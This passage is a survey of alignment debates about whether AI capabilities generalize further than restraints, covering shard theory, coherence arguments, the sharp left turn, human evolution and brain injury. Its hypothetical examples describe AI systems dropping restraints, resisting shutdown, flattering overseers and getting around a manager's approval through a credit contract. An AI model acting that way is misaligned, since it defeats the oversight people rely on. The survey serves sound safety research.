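Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, starts from how reinforcement shapes behaviour. It holds that rewards build up many separate influences on decisions, called shards, with no need for a central objective behind them. Each shard becomes active in situations like those that formed it. For example, a person's wish to help a friend may be strong when the friend is in the room and weak when they are out of sight.

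Defenders of wrapper-minds accept that agents may go through such a stage, but argue that an agent in unfamiliar surroundings will need something above the shards that can create new ones and override old ones. Shard theorists reply that this machinery could itself be a tool that certain situations trigger. An agent might habitually stop to think when nothing looks familiar, and otherwise leave its planner idle. It might also endorse several of its values without ranking them completely, and so not want to remake itself to serve only one.

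This is a serious objection to the idea that training produces a single goal, but a weaker one to premise 1. People sympathetic to shard theory often grant that human planning can serve many different goals, including many that evolution never selected for. Shard theory adds to the rival picture a reason to think that restraints might stay in control. If "do not deceive the user" is one of the shards that direct the planner, the planner has no separate purpose that would lead it to override that shard.

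Other writers deny that people have a general planning faculty and describe human planning as a collection of habits that people copy from each other. When someone orders a cake a week before they want to eat it, the delay makes it hard for the brain to link the pleasure of eating to the act of ordering. It is simpler to suppose that the person learned from others that one can order food in advance. Similarly, many school-leavers look at universities because people their age do so, not because they have calculated what would serve their long-term goals. Habits that happen to achieve things gain prestige and spread, so the surviving ones look like the work of a planner.

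The evidence for this view is mostly introspection, and the view has trouble explaining how people handle novel tasks. Wentworth describes a colleague who had to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and build a prototype of an office. He did most of the jobs on his list only once, and did them reasonably well. He may have recombined patterns he had copied, but a system that can do that for almost any task is close to what others mean by a general planner. The view also allows for a general capacity to learn, so it distinguishes intelligence from agency more than it denies a general capability core. It suggests that AI models trained on human writing could pick up planning as a set of human habits, perhaps with some of the accompanying restraints.

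A different criticism is that beliefs and values cannot be cleanly separated in any realistic mind. Its supporters call the relation between intelligence and goals oblique, meaning that the two are not fully independent, but greater intelligence does not lead to one particular goal either. Suppose an assistant's aim is to do what its user wants. As it learns about shared accounts, forwarded messages and people who change their minds, its idea of "the user" and of "wants" will change, and its aim will change with them, even though nobody has trained it on a new goal. If this is typical, a system's goal is not a free parameter that stays fixed while its abilities grow. Alignment could still fail as predicted, because goals that shift whenever understanding improves might shift in directions that nobody intended.

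According to the argument from selection pressure, which appeared in 2026, some goals could not survive the growth of intelligence. A system becomes highly intelligent only if something drives it to keep thinking and learning, so a goal that suppressed this drive would leave the system less capable. For example, a mind might have a simple module that scores possible futures by the number of paperclips in them, while all its other parts grow more sophisticated. Those parts might develop drives of their own and learn to work around the module. On this view, a brilliant mind devoted to a stupid goal is possible, but training is unlikely to produce it.

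The usual reply is that a drive to think need not be a final goal. A system that wanted paperclips could spend a very long time improving its intelligence because that would lead to more paperclips. Researchers who share MIRI's outlook can also accept much of the criticism. They can agree that early systems would probably not keep their original goals, and expect them to settle on a goal only after becoming more intelligent. The two sides then disagree mainly about what that later goal would be. Selection would remove goals that stop a system from growing more capable, but it would not remove the goal of curing diseases or the goal of filling the world with paperclips.

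## Theory: whether the prediction holds for a system without such a core

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to write its software, negotiate with its suppliers and keep its accounts. The system's capabilities and goals are entangled, and one of its habits is to ask a manager before it moves money.

For a system like this, premise 1 is false and premise 4 has little to support it. The prediction could still come true if the system stopped being a bundle, or if its skills carried over to new work, such as buying other companies, but its restraints did not. Each way this might happen requires a further premise in place of the missing core.

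### Systems that resolve their own conflicts

Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" in which no separate goal directs the rest. Some readers had taken him to mean that a practical AI would keep a single objective in a "goal slot", and that the hard part was putting the right objective there. The eventual behavior of such a messy mind will depend on the details of how it reflects and resolves its internal tensions. By the time it is far more intelligent than people, he expects it to behave as though it had one goal and not to let anyone change that goal. He guesses that its internal structure will have become tidy by then too.

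On this view, capabilities become separable from goals only after the system reflects. The bundle view can still be right about the systems that developers train and test, but the separation comes too late for developers to use.

Soares illustrates the difficulty with the problem of designing an AI that actually pursues as much diamond as possible. People often respond with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He thinks this misses the point, because a partial concern for diamonds is one more drive in a messy collection, and nobody knows how it would change when the AI reflects.

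A discussion of Soares's clarification gives an example of what reflection might do. Suppose an AI likes to make water, and then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form, deuterium. If one part of the AI favours ordinary water and another favours heavy water, the AI may spend much of its effort undoing its own work. It could settle on heavy water alone, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water. Soares claims only that very capable agents stop fighting themselves, and either settlement would achieve that. An AI that made heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and ordinary water on other days could be stable in principle, but each part would gain by disabling the other or by agreeing to a compromise.

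When the manager is on holiday, the system's habit of asking her before moving the company's money conflicts with its habit of paying suppliers on time. The system could resolve the conflict by deciding that either approval or prompt payment matters more, but nothing in the accounts shows which decision is correct.

The argument also assumes that the system can examine and rewrite its tendencies in every area of its work, and that the result will probably differ from what the developers intended in ways that matter. The first assumption brings back some of the generality that the bundle was supposed to lack, because the same process has to reconcile tendencies in areas as different as accounting and negotiation. A bundle whose habits of reflection were also local might revise its tendencies in bookkeeping and leave the rest unchanged.

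The better objection is that the result may not differ much from the starting point. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, considers a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one, then trade the red one back for ten, and so lose five. It can fix the problem by valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. Doing so gives it no reason to start wanting something unrelated, such as red squares. Likewise, if the company's system starts with mostly decent tendencies, one would expect it to settle on a decent compromise between them.

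However, AI Impacts also argues that removing inconsistency makes an agent more forceful. An agent that sometimes pushes for an outcome and sometimes against it has little effect on the world, so a small fault in its tendencies may matter more once it becomes consistent. The objection is also weaker for restraints than for preferences. A system can blend a liking for low prices with a liking for good relations with suppliers, but it cannot keep both a rule always to ask and a rule never to delay. If it dropped the rule about asking, it would still be close to where it started. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects restraints in particular to be dropped in such conflicts, but his reason is again premise 4, which assumes a system that reasons about consequences across all its work.

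Other critics doubt that capable systems become coherent. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* and *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* use "strong coherence" for the behaviour of an agent that maximizes a single fixed utility function. People and other animals do not behave like this. The critics argue that search processes such as gradient descent and natural selection do not produce strongly coherent systems, and that more selection pressure or scale does not push systems towards strong coherence.

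*Agency and Coherence* argues, to the contrary, that an agent can become coherent without any central mechanism. In its example, an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, so it has lost an apple. Training that penalizes such losses makes the agent's small parts consistent with each other, and they can add up to a coherent whole, as photons in a laser end up in step.

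If so, a bundle could become coherent without ever acquiring a core. But coherence here only means not working against oneself. A person can coherently want to do good work, see friends and have enough leisure to avoid burning out, and an AI could have similarly varied aims. As one commenter on Soares's clarification pointed out, an agent might also remain unsure what its own goals mean, and so avoid irreversible actions. There is therefore much less reason to expect reflection to end in one definite goal than to expect it to remove obvious waste.

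### Bundles that training replaces

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that the process producing an agent can also have an incentive to make it more coherent, so pressure towards coherence need not come from the system's own reflection.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a review of Soares's essay, describes how this might happen in reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding success. At first the network is a loose collection of algorithms and rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. The parts that are better at achieving long-term goals contribute more to the network's performance, so each training step makes the whole network a little more like them. The change could also be abrupt, as in "grokking", where a network that has only memorized its training examples starts to solve new ones after much further training.

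In either case, the new agent may not have the old goals. The loose collection stored its goals in many scattered rules, and a coherent agent would store goals in some other form. Training favours the coherent agent because it performs better, whether or not it has the same goals as the collection.

Suppose the company's current system scores 90 in training, and two possible coherent agents would each score 95. One wants the company to do well, and the other wants managers to approve of its reports. As long as good work and approval go together in training, the reward favours both agents equally over the current system.

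On this account, a bundle would not take the sharp left turn while it remained a bundle. The account also assumes that training eventually builds a core, and that the core does not inherit the bundle's goals. All the doubts about whether training finds a general planner therefore apply here too, including the worry that gradient descent may never reach a planner that is useless until most of it is in place. The reviewer suggests that a distant coherent agent might still be "visible to the gradient", but gives no argument, and admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well.

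The premise about inheritance is also doubtful. Training adjusts the existing network, so a new agent would probably develop from concepts and habits already there. Training for good conduct can also continue throughout the change. If the developers of the company's system added audits that exposed flattering reports, the approval-seeking agent might score 93 while the other still scored 95.

One commenter on Soares's essay argued that gradual progress in general lets developers correct each failure as it appears and keep reinforcing corrigibility in new settings. The commenter saw two limits. Beyond some level of ability, people can no longer tell whether a system's outputs are good, so they cannot supply the corrections. And even if one developer goes slowly, another may not.

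The replacement account is therefore most worrying if the change is abrupt or happens in work that people cannot check, though the mechanism does not imply either condition.

### Systems that change their own situation

Byrnes describes a loop of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. This loop is a reason for concern even if the bundle never reorganizes itself, because the loop keeps changing the system's situation.

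The selection step can use checks from outside the system. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, had a built-in simulator that could recognize checkmate. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. But people built modern mathematics without proof assistants, because mathematicians can judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Byrnes calls this ability discernment. It works in areas with no automatic checker, such as law, military strategy and running a business, and it improves with practice. He thinks it matters more than the amount of new data, because it determines which experiments are worth doing and what to conclude from them.

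The last step is accumulation, as when a person permanently drops a belief after realizing it makes no sense, or a healthy science removes refuted ideas from its textbooks. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do anything like this to a significant degree. Unless developers trained them further, they kept what they had worked out only within a single context window, the limited text a model can consider at once. He warned that unreleased models might already be changing this, so we can't apply his judgement to later systems. Later that year, in *Foom & Doom 2*, he again predicted that future AIs would be capable of open-ended autonomous learning and that this would cause severe alignment problems.

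Suppose the company's system spends a year inventing better ways to run the business. One of its inventions is a contract under which suppliers extend credit automatically, so the system can commit the company to large purchases without moving any money. It still asks the manager before it moves money, and nothing has overridden that habit. But the habit no longer serves its purpose, because the system can make large purchases without asking.

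The prediction could hold this way even for a system that remains a bundle of separate abilities. This also requires that the system change its circumstances faster than anyone updates its restraints, and that those restraints depend on the old circumstances. Either requirement can be challenged.

One of the grounds for optimism Byrnes considers is that people will take part in each step and can say what they want as new options appear. People use AI models this way now, but he thinks it will not last, because someone will build systems that can run the whole process alone. He adds that anyone who expects AI to make alignment research ten times faster is already assuming such systems.

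Another hope is that a system will be inventive only about its assigned task, such as choosing a factory site, and not about new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares has argued that open-ended invention requires a system to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider its aims. Byrnes is not sure he agrees, and he regards this step as neither safe by default nor doomed. The bundle view somewhat supports the hope, because a system might be inventive about factories without being inventive about its own motives. But the contract with the suppliers shows that a system can escape a restraint merely by being inventive about business.

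The best objection is that a restraint need not be tied to particular circumstances. The rule "ask before moving money" fails when the new contract arrives, but "ask before committing the company to anything the manager would want to know about" still works. A commenter on Byrnes's review argued that motives expressed in concepts generalize much further than motives based on simple perceptions. Another pointed out that language models have learned from case law, philosophy books and millions of personal anecdotes, which give them a far more detailed account of what people want than a handful of basic drives could.

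Byrnes replies that concepts also change as a system learns, as an assistant's concept of "the user" might. He thinks no historical precedent shows what would happen to a motive tied to a learned concept if that concept kept changing. That seems right, but it makes the outcome uncertain without making failure likely.

He also describes an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers give AIs social and moral drives that people are happy with and then accept whatever the AIs come to want, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. He does not think current training does this. This option would also change what counts as success, because unintended conduct would no longer be a failure.

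Byrnes expects the transition to autonomous learning to be more gradual than a single training run. He thinks it might take a couple of years, although he expects developers to waste that time. His argument supports the claim that old alignment methods will stop working, but not the claim that there will be a sudden jump. It also gives no reason to expect the failures to share a direction; the company's system, for example, bought on credit for reasons other than avoiding its manager.

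### Skills that correct themselves

Unequal training pressure might be enough for the prediction to hold, even without reflection, replacement or autonomous invention. A 2026 version of this argument includes two reasons why skill recovers from mistakes in training but good conduct does not.

Almost any training improves general ability, even training that goes wrong. If developers meant to train a model on weather records but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, it would learn little about the weather but a great deal about other things. A system that cheats its grader still gets practice at finding clever solutions. Training for good conduct tolerates fewer mistakes. If human raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the system learns to be agreeable. Good motives can even put a system at a disadvantage in training. An AI with something like human empathy might pause during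 ten million calculus exercises to consider whether they were a good use of its time, and so lose out to one that did not care. Developers could then be selecting for the wrong motives even in the cases they were watching.

The second reason concerns mistakes that remain after training. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems about logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it looks for the error and learns to ignore the rule. Suppose it has also learned to like making people psychologically dependent on it. It might notice this desire, but no calculation will fail because of it. Whether the model tries to remove the desire depends on its other desires. It might decide to give up flattery, give up kindness, or combine the two into a new trait.

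In a bundle, this correction would happen one domain at a time. A model that had stopped using the false rule in bridge design might still use it in pharmacology. But the rule would cause failures there too, and the model could correct it again. This also assumes that the system can learn from its failures in each new domain and starts with enough relevant skill to notice them. Over time, its skills would improve one by one, but its tendencies would not.

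The phrase "capabilities generalize further than alignment" can mean two things here. One is that a system learns to be honest but stays honest in fewer new situations than it stays competent. The other is that training on human feedback teaches a system to be competent but never really teaches it to be honest, because many other dispositions earn the same reward. Unequal training pressure mainly supports the second reading, and a defender of the argument agreed that this was the intended meaning when asked about the distinction. On this reading, the failure would be present from the start, and a new domain would only reveal it.

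This version assumes little about what is inside a network but, like premise 3 on its own, it gives no reason to expect the failures to share a direction. It implies that the system's faults will persist and that its growing competence will make them more serious.

One objection is that a system could use its knowledge of human values to correct its conduct. Language models have to predict what people write, so they have probably learned a good deal about what people value. One participant in the exchange that led to the 2026 argument accepted this, but said that the knowledge is not connected to the model's actions in the right way, and that current training tends to produce many special cases instead. An entangled bundle would be such a collection. The ideal would be to tie the model's behaviour to its concept of human values, so that it could detect an unkind habit much as it detects a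 false rule about logarithms.

Under the 2026 argument, good conduct could in principle correct itself if a model wanted to have the values its trainers want it to have. Training would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate, which takes deliberate work, whereas skill corrects itself without any. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that one attempt to shape a model's outlook before its final training had effects that weakened in situations less like the training material.

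### The case that alignment generalizes further

Some researchers think instead that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to score answers, and the main model (the policy) then learns to produce answers that score well. The conjecture is that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy.

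Millidge offers several reasons to expect this. Reward models are often tiny additions to a large model, sometimes a single layer, and they work well even though developers put little effort into training them. This suggests that once a model understands the world, judging outcomes takes little extra machinery. Checking something is often easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. Adults seldom get into trouble by mistaking bad situations for good ones.

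He also points out that uncertainty about values is easier to handle than uncertainty about facts. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but it cannot achieve anything difficult by making a similar assumption about how the world works.

These are good reasons to expect advanced systems to understand what people want, but weaker reasons to expect them to act on that understanding. A reward model judges outputs during training and is not ordinarily used when the finished system runs. Millidge says he does not fully understand how to instil values in agents that rely partly on learned habits, as the company's system does. He also warns that a policy optimizing directly against a much weaker reward model may find outputs that score well but are bad.

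Caution also requires the system to detect when it is uncertain. The company's system was not uncertain about the new contract, because nothing about the contract looked like moving money.

Checking something can be harder than producing it. A programmer may write an application in a week, but showing that nobody can hack it could take far longer. Critics of Millidge's argument add that judging whether an action will have good consequences overall may be similarly hard. A described outcome, such as a plague, is easy to judge, but a system choosing what to do has to judge proposed actions, which is hard when their consequences are unclear.

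Quintin Pope describes the same gap between judging and producing as the condition for autonomous learning. A system can teach itself in a domain if it can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, because it can then produce many, score them and train on the best. So if Millidge is right that judging is generally easier than producing, systems will find it easier both to learn human values and to improve their skills without human help. We therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether they will get further in learning values or in improving skills.

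Pope's own case for optimism relies more on experience with training. He argues that training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act in similar ways in similar circumstances. He also argues that the abilities that had emerged in language models by then, such as accurate English-French translation, had not undone the methods used to align them. The prediction requires future abilities to depart from this pattern by arriving close together and having a much larger combined effect. Pope sees no support for that in human evolution. A critic replied that the small advances on Pope's list were never likely to break alignment, and that the large ones are the reason for concern.

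Pope's view fits the bundle well, since a bundle's skills and tendencies both depend on how much a new situation resembles old ones. If a new domain is too unfamiliar for the restraints to work, it should often be too unfamiliar for the skills to work either. However, a skill and a restraint may depend on different kinds of resemblance. For the company's system, buying on credit involves much the same negotiation as ordinary purchasing but hardly resembles moving money, so the negotiating skill could carry over while a restraint on moving money does not.

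Different parts of alignment may also generalize differently. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that corrigibility generalizes very badly, ordinary values moderately well, and principles for weighing values against each other very well. If that is right, Millidge and Soares could both be correct, since Millidge writes mostly about judging outcomes, and Soares's main example is a system that stops accepting shutdown.

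Byrnes adds that some tasks require an AI to question human preferences. He thinks governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though the risks far exceed the benefits. An AI that followed its users' preferences would help with this research. To try to talk them out of it, an AI would need good judgement from some other source, and the ease of learning human preferences doesn't help with that. This is an objection to relying on obedient AI, but not a reason to think that obedience will fail to generalize.

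### One turn or many small failures

How dangerous a bundle would be depends heavily on whether its skills and restraints succeed or fail together. Suppose that a plan to defraud suppliers requires negotiation, bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting and forecasting. Each of these five skills has a probability of 0.8 of transferring to the new task. Each also has a restraint attached, such as a habit of refusing to draft misleading contracts, which has a probability of 0.5 of failing there. The plan goes ahead only if all five skills transfer and no working restraint blocks it.

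| Assumption | Calculation | Probability that the plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The skills transfer together and the restraints fail together | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The skills transfer independently, and only one restraint, at the final decision, matters | 0.8⁵ × 0.5 | 0.16 |
| The skills transfer together, the restraints fail independently, and any one can block the plan | 0.8 × 0.5⁵ | 0.025 |
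| Everything is independent, and any one restraint can block the plan | 0.8⁵ × 0.5⁵ | 0.01 |

The chance that a given skill transfers and the chance that a given restraint fails are the same in every row, yet the results differ by a factor of about forty. A general core that lost its restraints would be in the top row, and a bundle of unrelated skills, each with its own working veto, in the bottom row.

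If each skill is closely tied to its restraint, the figure can be lower still. Suppose a restraint always fails when its skill does, because both depend on the same resemblance to familiar work. The restraint fails with probability 0.5, but in 0.2 of all cases the skill fails too. The probability that the skill transfers and the restraint fails is therefore 0.3, and the plan goes ahead with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. In the opposite case, the restraint fails only when the skill transfers. The probability for each pair is 0.5, and the plan goes ahead with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

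The bundle would also give more warning. When the restraints fail independently, at least one of the five fails in about 97% of cases, although the plan goes ahead in only 1%. Developers would have many chances to see the system draft a misleading contract or falsify an account before all five restraints failed at once. They would see no such partial failures if the restraints failed together.

But a low probability for each plan is reassuring only if there are few plans. With 50 independent opportunities, each with a probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one harmful plan goes ahead is about 40%, the same as in the top row. With 100, it is about 63%. These figures are probably too high because real plans would share skills and restraints, but a widely used system would have far more than 100 opportunities. Premise 4 would raise the risk because a system that searched for a way around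 its restraints could try many plans in pursuit of one aim.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith considers the most fundamental problem to be "generalization without room for mistakes", which roughly means ensuring that AIs reject catastrophically dangerous actions when even one failure would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. A bundle with scattered faults could fall short of this standard without ever taking a sharp left turn. *To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* makes the related point that whether alignment generalizes further than capability does not determine whether it generalizes far enough.

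A bundle's restraints could also fail together even if its skills have nothing in common. The same raters, with the same blind spots, might have trained all five restraints. Or every restraint might depend on one cue, such as signs that a person is checking the work, and fail without it. If the skills in the example transfer independently but the restraints fail as a group, the plan goes ahead with probability 0.8⁵ × 0.5, or about 0.16, sixteen times the probability with independent restraints. Alignment could then collapse in many domains at once without any general capability core, because the restraints shared a weakness.

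## Evidence from human evolution and brain injury

Humans are the main example in the sharp left turn argument because no other species has developed such general abilities, and nobody designed the process that produced them. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in the carrier's relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It never selected our ancestors for skill at rocket engineering, yet people have landed on the Moon. They have also invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

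Soares explains these two achievements together. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of fitness, because they cannot reason about it. Humans can reason about fitness, but they did not start eating and having sex for its sake.

People draw two inferences from human evolution. Selection did not reward skill at physics, but that skill came along with others that selection did reward, so general ability might have a simple core that a search process can find while optimizing for something else. And humans did not adopt fitness as their goal even once they understood it, so greater ability might not bring a system's goals closer to what it was optimized for. The two inferences rest on different facts, so someone can accept that human goals failed to track fitness and still doubt that human ability has a core.

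### Whether culture explains the jump

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities grew so quickly because of culture, not a sudden change in the brain. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn dies with them. The next generation inherits only genes, which one round of selection has changed slightly. Humans also inherit some of what their parents' generation learned.

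Pope estimates the difference this makes. If a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate is crude, since it counts an update to one brain as equal to a round of selection on a whole species, but the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. Culture would still be about 120 times faster if only one part in 10 million were passed on.

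On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but the improvement mattered little until culture allowed learning to accumulate. It attributes the breadth of human ability to the many generations of people who extended the material available to learn from into more and more domains, partly through science.

Pope argues that AI developers could not make a comparable gain by preserving learning that is now wasted. They train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest one. Pope also points to experiments in which an outer training process shapes an inner one, as evolution shaped brains. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner process, and later researchers got about the same performance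 with almost none of it.

This is a strong objection to predicting a sudden jump in AI from the one in humans, but a weaker objection to the idea of a core. Culture explains why calculus exists, but not why a child can learn it. A baby born 100,000 years ago and raised today could presumably learn calculus, while a chimpanzee raised in the same house could not. So human brains already had some general capacity that selection had not tuned for calculus. That capacity might be a single reasoning and planning structure, as premise 1 requires, or an unusual talent for picking up other people's habits.

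"Culture" may also be too broad a name for the cause. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) cites Jan Kulveit's point that researchers disagree about which innovation mattered. It could have been symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures.

Pope thinks AI could still progress rapidly if AIs contributed to AI research or collected their own training data. He considers the second riskier because a model's values come largely from its data. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, and thinks developers could study both processes in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), objects that humans made the turn through these same mechanisms, by Pope's own account. Pope grants a resemblance, so they disagree mainly about the size of the jump. Pope's billionfold disparity is a reason to expect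 a smaller jump in AI, but even a much smaller one could be too fast for developers to handle.

### Byrnes's reply and the story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to the details of AI training. But he thinks Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, and leaves out how they select ideas and build on them, which autonomous learning also requires. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone outside humanity giving them bigger brains or better lessons. He expects the sharp left turn to come when AIs can also improve without outside help.

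He therefore offers a different comparison, in which the genome corresponds to a program's code and a person's lifetime to its training. A fictional demigod called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have nearly the highest fitness possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them brains that learn, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food that grows with hunger. She tests the design in Africa, makes some adjustments, and leaves.

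Humans evolved hunger and a drive for novelty, but not a desire for reproductive fitness itself. That hardly mattered in the environment in which they evolved, but it matters much more now that people have created so many new options. In 2025, people take Ozempic to suppress their hunger and hormones to prevent pregnancy. The drive for novelty, which once led people to explore their surroundings, now leads them to play video games on the sofa. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter.

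Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years, because new options keep appearing as long as people keep inventing things. This is his answer to the suggestion that the human case was a one-time release of wasted learning.

Ev was absent the whole time, but developers can be present during training. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean how far a learning process can go before something corrects it, and asks how much slack AI training allows. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning and gets one reward at the end has more slack than one that gets feedback on every output. A commenter replied that measuring slack would not settle the dispute. In the commenter's view, people on Pope's side would worry if there were a lot of slack, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still worry if there were little, because they doubt that developers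 could or would intervene well.

Ev designs the learning algorithm and the drives as separate parts, so the story assumes that capability and goals are separable and cannot be evidence that they are. Current language models have no such list of drives, and training adjusts the same network to improve both its knowledge and its conduct. The story shows how goals can go wrong in a mind with Ev's design, but the dispute is about whether training produces such minds.

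The evidence from human evolution gives some support to premise 4, that a capable system overrides restraints that get in its way. Someone who takes Ozempic to lose weight is overriding a drive that conflicts with one of their goals. But the most common pattern Byrnes finds is that people satisfy their innate drives more directly than they could before, through ice cream, video games and social media. If AIs followed this pattern, their failures would share a direction, towards stronger stimulation but not necessarily towards avoiding shutdown. The pattern is also not inevitable for an individual. Byrnes remarks that he does not want to take cocaine, even though it would act on his reward system.

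### Whether human goals failed at all

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans with reproduction. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence often broke the link with reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. He adds that some people seem to pursue something like fitness, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines.

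Critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. One commenter imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than others of their species, but each copy slightly reduces how many offspring everyone has. The gene spreads until every member has it, even if the species then dies out. Selection therefore did not reward having a large population. By the relative standard, people who could have many children but choose to have one or two are doing badly.

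Cannell answers that the exact measure of fitness is unimportant. Pessimists predict that AI will cause human extinction, which corresponds to a score of zero, and humans have scored far above zero on any reasonable measure. This is a fair point about the human outcome so far, but it does not show that people want what selection rewarded. The score may also fall. As Byrnes notes, birth rates in most countries are well below the 2.1 children per woman needed for a stable population.

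Katja Grace (2024) uses a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* She argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of existing for a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Several commenters objected that selection among individuals does not work this way, because it can favour a trait that drives the whole group extinct. A more important objection for AI is that survival helps with almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that people want it. If an AI also proved very good at surviving, that would not be evidence that it shared its developers' other aims.

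Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether there was ever a goal of fitness for people to abandon. He imagines breeding moths to be lighter in color. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a light gene, 48 have one light and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each of these 80 moths passes on 100 gene copies, the population's 120 light copies become 5,400 and its 80 dark copies become 2,600. Fitness here is the number of new copies per original copy, which is 45 for the light gene and 32.5 for the dark gene. Sotala was selecting for lightness, and fitness only measures how strongly he did so.

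Sotala argues that people still have the motives that selection gave them, including the desires to have children and to protect them, alongside other desires that compete with these. Long before modern contraception, people limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Modern family sizes may result from the same motives in conditions closer to those of foragers. In nature, the favoured traits also keep changing. For example, factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. He concludes that an AI trained towards one constant standard should keep to it even more reliably.

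That conclusion follows only if training distinguishes the standard from its substitutes. A constant standard does not help if two aims earn the same reward under it, as premise 3 describes. The target in reinforcement learning can also shift, especially when several agents learn together. But Sotala is right that modern people still have the drives that selection favoured, though they now act on them in a different environment.

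In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares says it should be uncontroversial that people do not literally optimize for fitness. A fitness maximizer would accept an offer to replace its enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Most parents would go on loving their children if the children swapped their genomes for silicon, even though the parents' genetic fitness would collapse.

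He also makes a claim he regards as more controversial, that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. He argues that small mismatches grow as a system gains more options. In the example of the silicon children, a new technology could completely separate loving one's children from spreading one's genes, which have gone together for all of human history.

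This dispute is mostly about which outcome to count as success. The participants largely agree that selection gave people a set of drives that used to promote fitness, not a wish to maximize it. This is good evidence that selecting for an outcome need not produce a mind that wants it, but weaker evidence about what happens to a trained system in new situations. Pope points out that nobody was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. Each person starts learning from scratch at birth, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs of the same program.

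The usual explanation of human motives also resembles the bundle more than the core. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes the taste for sugar and fat as an adaptation to near-starvation and a diet of apples and roast rabbit, which people still act on now that chocolate is cheap. In the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced the idea of a fitness-maximizing mind with one of many specialized adaptations, such as those for finding food, choosing mates and caring for kin. The sharp left turn argument is compatible with specialized motives, but it requires reasoning to be general and separable from them, and evidence on both points has to come from the brain.

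### A patient who kept his intelligence

EVR was a successful accountant with a wife and children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from behind his forehead, and he lost tissue from both frontal lobes, including their lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) described what followed in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*.

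EVR still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and he did well on memory tests and standard tests of frontal-lobe function. But he went into business with a partner of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs. His marriage ended, and he soon married and divorced again. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' seating, menus and management and still not decide where to eat.

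He still knew how people ought to behave. In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy due to ventromedial frontal damage*, Saver and Damasio (1991) asked him about hypothetical social problems and moral dilemmas. He could suggest solutions, foresee their consequences and reason about right and wrong at least as well as healthy people, but he did not act on this knowledge when similar problems arose in his own life.

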